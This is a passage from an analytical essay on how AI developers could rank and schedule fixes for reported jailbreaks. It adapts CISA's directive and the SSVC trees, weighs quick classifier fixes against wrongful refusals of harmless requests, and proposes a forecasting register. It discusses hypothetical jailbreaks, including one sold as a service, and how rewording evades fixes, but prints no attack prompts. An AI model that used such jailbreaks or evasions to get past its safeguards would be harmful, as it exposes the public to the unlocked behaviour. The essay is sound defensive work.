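Errors of this size are likely in the early days, when a developer may not know whether ten people or a hundred have a jailbreak. The next table shows the priorities the developer would have calculated with the correct number of uses.

| Actual number of uses | Mild | Service | Dangerous | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 12,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | Mild, service, dangerous |
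| Mild: a tenth | 1,200 | 10,000 | 6,000 | Service, dangerous, mild |
| Service: ten times | 12,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 | Service, mild, dangerous |
| Service: a tenth | 12,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | Mild, dangerous, service |
| Dangerous: ten times | 12,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | Dangerous, mild, service |
| All three: ten times | 120,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | Mild, service, dangerous |

If all three forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the order stays the same, though the developer will misjudge how many people to put on the work. An error in only one forecast is more serious, because four of the six possible tenfold errors change the order. The other two (ten times as many uses of the mild jailbreak, or a tenth as many of the dangerous one) only strengthen it.

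The expected number of uses is an average over the possible outcomes, so it can be far from the most likely one. Suppose the dangerous jailbreak will probably have 10 uses but might leak and have 100. If the chance of a leak is one in nine, the average is 20 uses and the jailbreak's priority rises to 12,000, the same as the mild one's. If a leak is any more likely than that, the dangerous jailbreak should be fixed first, even if it will probably stay obscure. A forecast of only the most likely number of uses is therefore not enough to order the fixes.

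A quick partial fix can also change the order. If one day's work could stop half the uses of the dangerous jailbreak, perhaps by blocking its known wording, that step would have a priority of 50,000 and should come first. The thorough fix could then wait until last, because it would prevent only another 40% of uses and its priority would be about 2,700.

Harm per use is probably even harder to estimate than the number of uses, and a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the ranking. A developer might therefore prefer a method that needs only rough answers.

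### Directive 26-04 as a model for deadlines

The US government adopted such a method for software on 10 June 2026. CISA's binding operational directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), is compulsory for federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems. In the accompanying bulletin, CISA (2026) says agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off work on lower-risk ones.

Under the directive, the urgency of a repair depends on four yes-or-no questions. Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed? Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Does a successful attack give total rather than partial control of the machine? CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machines are exposed.

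The four answers can combine in 16 ways. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a security vendor's guide, explains how these combinations map to five deadlines.

| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, and check for a break-in | The flaw is on the KEV list and gives total control |
| 3 days | The flaw is not on the list, but the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated and it gives total control |
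| 14 days | The flaw is on the list, but the other three answers are favourable |
| 60 days | The attack can be automated, but the other three answers are favourable |
| Next major upgrade | All four answers are favourable |

The three-day deadline includes weekends, according to 陳 (2026) in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a Taiwanese news report. An agency's deadline gets shorter as soon as CISA adds the flaw to its list, and longer if the agency takes the affected machine off the public internet.

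The permission to wait matters as much as the three-day limit. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed a fix in three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch.

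It is too early to know how well the directive works, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting its deadlines. CISA was already setting very short deadlines for individual flaws. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. But Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that an inspector general found over 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in an earlier directive on cloud security. The inspector general said CISA lacks the power to make them comply. An AI developer that sets its own deadlines has even less outside pressure to meet them, unless it publishes the results.

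A developer could adapt most of this to jailbreaks. It would ask whether the affected model is open to the public, whether its records show people actually using the jailbreak, whether someone without skill can run it, and whether it unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Publication or a first recorded use would shorten the deadline for a fix, as a KEV listing does.

CISA's check for earlier break-ins is also worth copying. Under its guidance for the most urgent flaws, agencies begin to assess their exposure within two hours of a KEV listing and finish a report on any compromise within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An AI developer can do the same for a jailbreak by searching past traffic for it. The search has to start soon, because a developer that keeps records for 30 days loses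 the oldest day of evidence each day.

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, now requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise. Providers may also reduce the danger by other means, such as making the flaw unreachable from the internet, until it no longer needs a full repair. A developer could likewise assume that a reported jailbreak is easy to copy until tests show otherwise, and restrict a risky feature while it builds a proper fix.

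The directive has one serious gap as a model for jailbreaks, because none of its four questions concerns harm to the public. The popular, mild jailbreak affects a public model, is in use and is easy to run. A software flaw that meets those three conditions gets a three-day deadline even if it gives only partial control, and the hacking service would not get a shorter one.

### SSVC and the decision to build a fix

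The directive draws on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which does include public harm. SSVC's recommendation depends on who is deciding. The version closest to a developer's problem is in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, which is for suppliers deciding how urgently to build a patch.

The supplier first records the state of exploitation as "none", "public proof of concept" or "active". Utility depends on whether an attacker can automate the attack and whether each target is rich in resources. It is "laborious" if neither is true, "efficient" if one is, and "super effective" if both are. Technical impact is partial or total. Public safety impact is minimal or significant, and significant covers major injuries, losses that could bankrupt several people, and anything worse.

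These answers give 36 combinations, each with one of four outcomes. "Defer" means no work for now, "scheduled" means a fix during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means a fix that takes people off other projects, and "immediate" means a fix that can draw on the whole organisation. The table applies CERT/CC's example tree to the three invented jailbreaks, treating a jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of behaviour as having total impact.

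| Jailbreak | Exploitation | Utility | Technical impact | Public safety impact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and mild | Active | Efficient | Partial | Minimal | Out-of-cycle |
| Sold as a service | Active | Efficient | Partial | Significant | Immediate |
| Obscure and dangerous | None | Efficient | Total | Significant | Out-of-cycle |

If someone posts the dangerous jailbreak on a public forum, its outcome becomes "immediate", even before anyone uses it. None of the outcomes depends on an estimate of the number of uses, so a tenfold error in that estimate would not change them. The drawback is that a mild jailbreak gets the same outcome with a hundred users as with ten million. The tree also does not account for how long a fix takes. A developer could use the tree to set deadlines and then apply the priority rule to jailbreaks with the same deadline. In this example, the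 service would come first and the mild jailbreak second.

CERT/CC's tree would probably be too demanding for a developer that receives many minor jailbreaks. Of the 36 combinations, 13 lead to "immediate", 14 to "out-of-cycle" and only one to "defer". That one requires that no public proof of concept exists, so a developer could never defer a jailbreak that somebody had posted in working form, however trivial. CERT/CC expects organisations to change the outcomes to suit their tolerance for risk, but to keep the definitions of the questions so that they can still compare decisions.

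The answer about harm can greatly change how many flaws get high priority. Koscinski and colleagues applied CISA's SSVC tree to 600 Microsoft flaws under different assumptions about the effect on an organisation's mission and on public well-being. Fewer than 60 flaws fell in the top three levels when they assumed a medium effect, but more than half did when they assumed a high one. A company that answered "significant" for every jailbreak, to be safe, would soon be unable to tell which to fix first.

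### The case for fixing everything fast

Developers might not need a forecast at all if they could fix jailbreaks quickly enough and with few side effects. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed training a classifier from one example of each jailbreak, as an alternative to seeking a model that nobody can jailbreak. The developer would watch for new techniques and block each one soon after it appeared. In their tests, the method modestly increased refusals of harmless queries.

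Later results, including Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining and Sangfor's updates within a day, have made the idea more convincing. At Sangfor's rate of about two hours of human work per threat, the 91 catalogued jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 would have taken about 180 hours, or one week for a team of five. A company with Anthropic's revenue can easily afford that. The real figure could be much higher, since Sangfor's product isn't a leading model with millions of users, but the backlog of known jailbreaks is evidently small enough that most of it doesn't have to wait for months.

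The better argument for forecasting is that a fix can also block harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day, and the fix for the mild jailbreak wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them. Over 30 days, the fix would block 3 million harmless requests and stop 60,000 uses of the jailbreak, or 50 wrongful refusals for each use stopped. It does more harm than good if one wrongful refusal does more than a fiftieth as much harm as one use of the jailbreak. If the jailbreak has only a tenth of the expected users, that threshold falls to a five-hundredth. A developer therefore needs the forecast to decide whether to release the fix, even if building it takes no work.

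Fixes may disrupt harmless use less than this. A careful classifier might add far fewer wrongful refusals, and a user whose request goes to an older model, as on Fable 5, often still gets an answer. But Anthropic's June classifier did block more harmless coding requests than the one it replaced. Wrongful refusals can also add up. If each of 100 separate fixes wrongly blocks a different 0.05% of harmless requests, together they block 5%. Retraining one classifier on all 100 jailbreaks avoids some of this, though the classifier may then catch fewer of them.

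Rewording also reduces the benefit of fixing a jailbreak quickly. If a fix stops every use for ten days, until a reworded version circulates, it stops only a third of the uses over 30 days. The developer can release another fix, but against a determined seller, finding and banning the accounts may be a better use of time.

A developer can use forecasts and still fix jailbreaks quickly. When a classifier update takes little work and blocks almost no harmless requests, the developer should release it without waiting for a forecast, since debating the forecast would take longer than the fix. Forecasting is worthwhile when a fix would block many legitimate requests, take weeks of work or require taking a model offline.

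### A fair test of the forecasts

Researchers would need a dated register of jailbreaks to find out whether the eight signals predict anything. An independent organisation could keep it. Each entry would record the day of discovery, the models affected and the state of every signal on that day. The entry could include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the prompt's text, instead of the prompt itself. That would be enough to prove later which prompt the entry referred to.

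Forecasters would then state the probability of a fixed event, for example that at least 1,000 unconnected accounts will try the jailbreak or a close variant within 30 days. They would submit one forecast on the day of registration and could add another a week later, but they couldn't change either one, so later information couldn't leak into them. The forecasts should stay private until the 30 days end, since a published list of the jailbreaks most likely to become popular would help make them popular.

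Developers would count the accounts in their own records, using a definition of "close variant" that everyone had agreed on beforehand. They benefit from low numbers, so an outside auditor should repeat some of the counts. The rules would also have to specify how to count the accounts of a service like Trim's.

The forecasts should compete with a simple base rate. Suppose 5% of jailbreaks in the previous year's register reached 1,000 accounts. This year there are 200 entries, of which 10 reach the threshold. Someone who gave every jailbreak a 5% chance would have a Brier score, the average squared error, of 0.0475. A forecaster gives 20 jailbreaks a 40% chance and the other 180 a 1% chance. Eight of the 20 spread, and two of the 180:

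Brier score = [8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.99² + 178 × 0.01²] / 200 = 0.034

This score is 29% lower than the base-rate score, so the forecaster has added information. The 20 flagged jailbreaks include eight of the ten that spread, or 80%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so one company's results for one year would not be enough to estimate it precisely. That would require several developers to pool their registers, or to maintain them for years.

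Quick fixes complicate the test because they cut a jailbreak's spread short. Counting blocked attempts helps, but people stop trying a prompt once it no longer works. For minor jailbreaks that unlock nothing dangerous, the developer could also choose at random which ones to fix at once and which to leave for 30 days. The unfixed group would show how jailbreaks spread without interference, and the difference between the groups would show how much use a quick fix prevents. This experiment would be indefensible for dangerous jailbreaks, so forecasts for those would have to rely partly on results from the minor ones.
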